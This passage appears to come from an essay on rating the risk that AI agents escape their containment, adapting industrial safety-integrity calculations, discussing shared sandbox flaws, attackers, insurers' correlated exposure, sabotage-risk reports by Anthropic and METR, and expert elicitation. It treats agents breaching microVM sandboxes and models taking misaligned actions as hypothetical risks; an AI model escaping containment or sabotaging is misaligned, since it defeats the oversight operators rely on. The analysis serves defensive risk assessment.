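These levels can sometimes settle a spending decision. Suppose that a plant needs its shut-off once a year, and each failure costs $2 million. A level 2 system fails less than 1% of the time, so its failures cost less than $20,000 a year on average. Upgrading to level 3 is therefore not worth $20,000 a year. Upgrading from level 1 to level 2 might be, but the operator would need to know where in each range the two systems fall.

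The association works through an example with three pressure sensors, a set of control modules and two valves. It combines failure rates for the parts, taken from reliability data and product certificates, to get a 0.129% chance that the system fails when needed, which reduces risk by a factor of 777. With more cautious assumptions about faults that affect several parts at once, the factor falls to 717. Allowing for faults that routine tests miss reduces it to 295. The system stays at level 2 throughout, so the level is less sensitive to these assumptions than the exact figure is.

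The valves account for about four-fifths of the original failure probability. Either valve can stop the flow alone, so the pair fails only if both valves do. The calculation assumes that 10% of dangerous faults affect both valves. By the association's formula, these shared faults make up about nine-tenths of the valves' contribution. A similar estimate for two stacked sandboxes would depend heavily on how many flaws they share, and no comparable data exist on that.

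### Why an attacker changes the calculation

Valves of the same type wear out in similar ways, and many plants record when they fail, so engineers can reasonably use past failure rates to predict future ones under similar conditions. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committees behind the safety standards included random failures in the probability calculation but left out systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or procedure. They reasoned that engineers could fix systematic failures permanently.

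Most containment failures would be systematic. A bug in one version of Firecracker is present in every copy of that version and doesn't develop through wear. The part of the standard that produces the probabilities therefore wouldn't cover it, even if no attacker were involved.

An attacker makes past failure rates even less useful. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin gives the example of an electrical protection device that malfunctions by accident once a year. An intruder who can reprogram it could make it malfunction the same way every day, even if someone keeps resetting it. The failure rate would rise 365-fold with no change in the device's design.

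Ladkin concludes that "probability" is the wrong word for the risk of an attack, because an attack depends on whether somebody has found a flaw, built a way to exploit it and decided to use it. Ladkin would instead record which of these steps attackers have yet to take. That record is useful, but the argument doesn't rule out probabilities, since EPSS already forecasts attackers' behaviour with some success. A better-supported conclusion is that a breach probability applies only to a particular environment, attacker and period of time, so a manufacturer can't print it permanently on a product as it can a safety integrity level.

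### How companies and insurers decide now

Most public rules for deploying agents are minimum requirements, like the taxonomy's checklist. AI companies' safety frameworks are often similar. They set a capability threshold, such as being able to help substantially with a serious cyberattack, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. For rules like these, a rating only has to rank environments from weaker to stronger containment, though someone still has to justify the thresholds.

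Companies also rate risk in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic rated the risk of its deployed models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (March 2026) agreed with a similar rating for Claude Opus 4.6, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The absence of major incidents depends on the model and its users as well as on any containment. In its October 2026 review of a later Anthropic report, METR judged that catastrophic risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

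No insurer appears to set prices by containment scores yet. That may change, since the insurance broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that nobody designed for autonomous systems, according to an industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026). A new company, Harbor, launched in October 2026 with $10 million to handle the risks of deploying agents (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*).

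An insurer would need to know how likely its customers are to be breached together, as well as each customer's chance of a breach. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $2 million. If the breaches are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, or $20 million. If all the customers use the same sandbox and the only danger is a flaw that would expose all of them at once, the average is still $20 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $2 billion. A containment score for each customer wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

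### Asking experts for probabilities

An operator without failure data can ask experts for ranges. Krisper recommends estimating each quantity as a range instead of putting it into a category, then simulating many combinations and looking at the spread of possible losses.

In the upgrade example, suppose experts put the annual chance of a breach at level 3 between 0.5% and 4%, and expect the upgrade to prevent between 20% and 80% of breaches. The upgrade would then save between $2,000 and $64,000 a year. If all values in each range are equally likely and the two quantities are independent, the average saving is $22,500, slightly more than the upgrade's $20,000 cost. But if the chance of a breach follows a log-uniform distribution, which makes it equally likely to fall between 0.5% and 1%, 1% and 2%, or 2% and 4%, the average saving is about $16,800, less than the upgrade costs.

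The experts' ranges show that this decision is close, but they don't settle it. The two options differ by only about $3,000 a year on average, so the operator could reasonably choose the one that is easier to run. The experts' uncertainty about the chance of a breach matters a lot to this decision, and a "level 3" rating would not have shown it.

Experts' ranges are often too narrow. Studies have repeatedly found that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the true answer falls outside much more than 10% of the time. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one of the structured methods meant to correct for this. In his method, experts also answer test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the right answers about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative.

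Abigail Colson and Cooke later examined 33 professional studies that used this method. In all but one, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally when the same questions were used to set the weights and test them. The advantage was smaller on questions held back for testing. This is good evidence for checking experts' accuracy instead of just averaging their opinions, but the studies covered fields other than agent containment, and their test questions had known answers. Hardly anyone has seen many agents escape from microVMs, so few containment experts have the kind of experience that good predictors of valve failures usually have.

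The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that experts who know the matrix in advance can produce biased estimates, intentionally or not. The organisers should therefore collect the ranges for the upgrade before telling anyone that the decision depends on one percentage point. They could also include questions whose answers they can check within weeks, such as how many of the next 200 test attacks will succeed or how many serious flaws researchers will report in an isolation engine this quarter.
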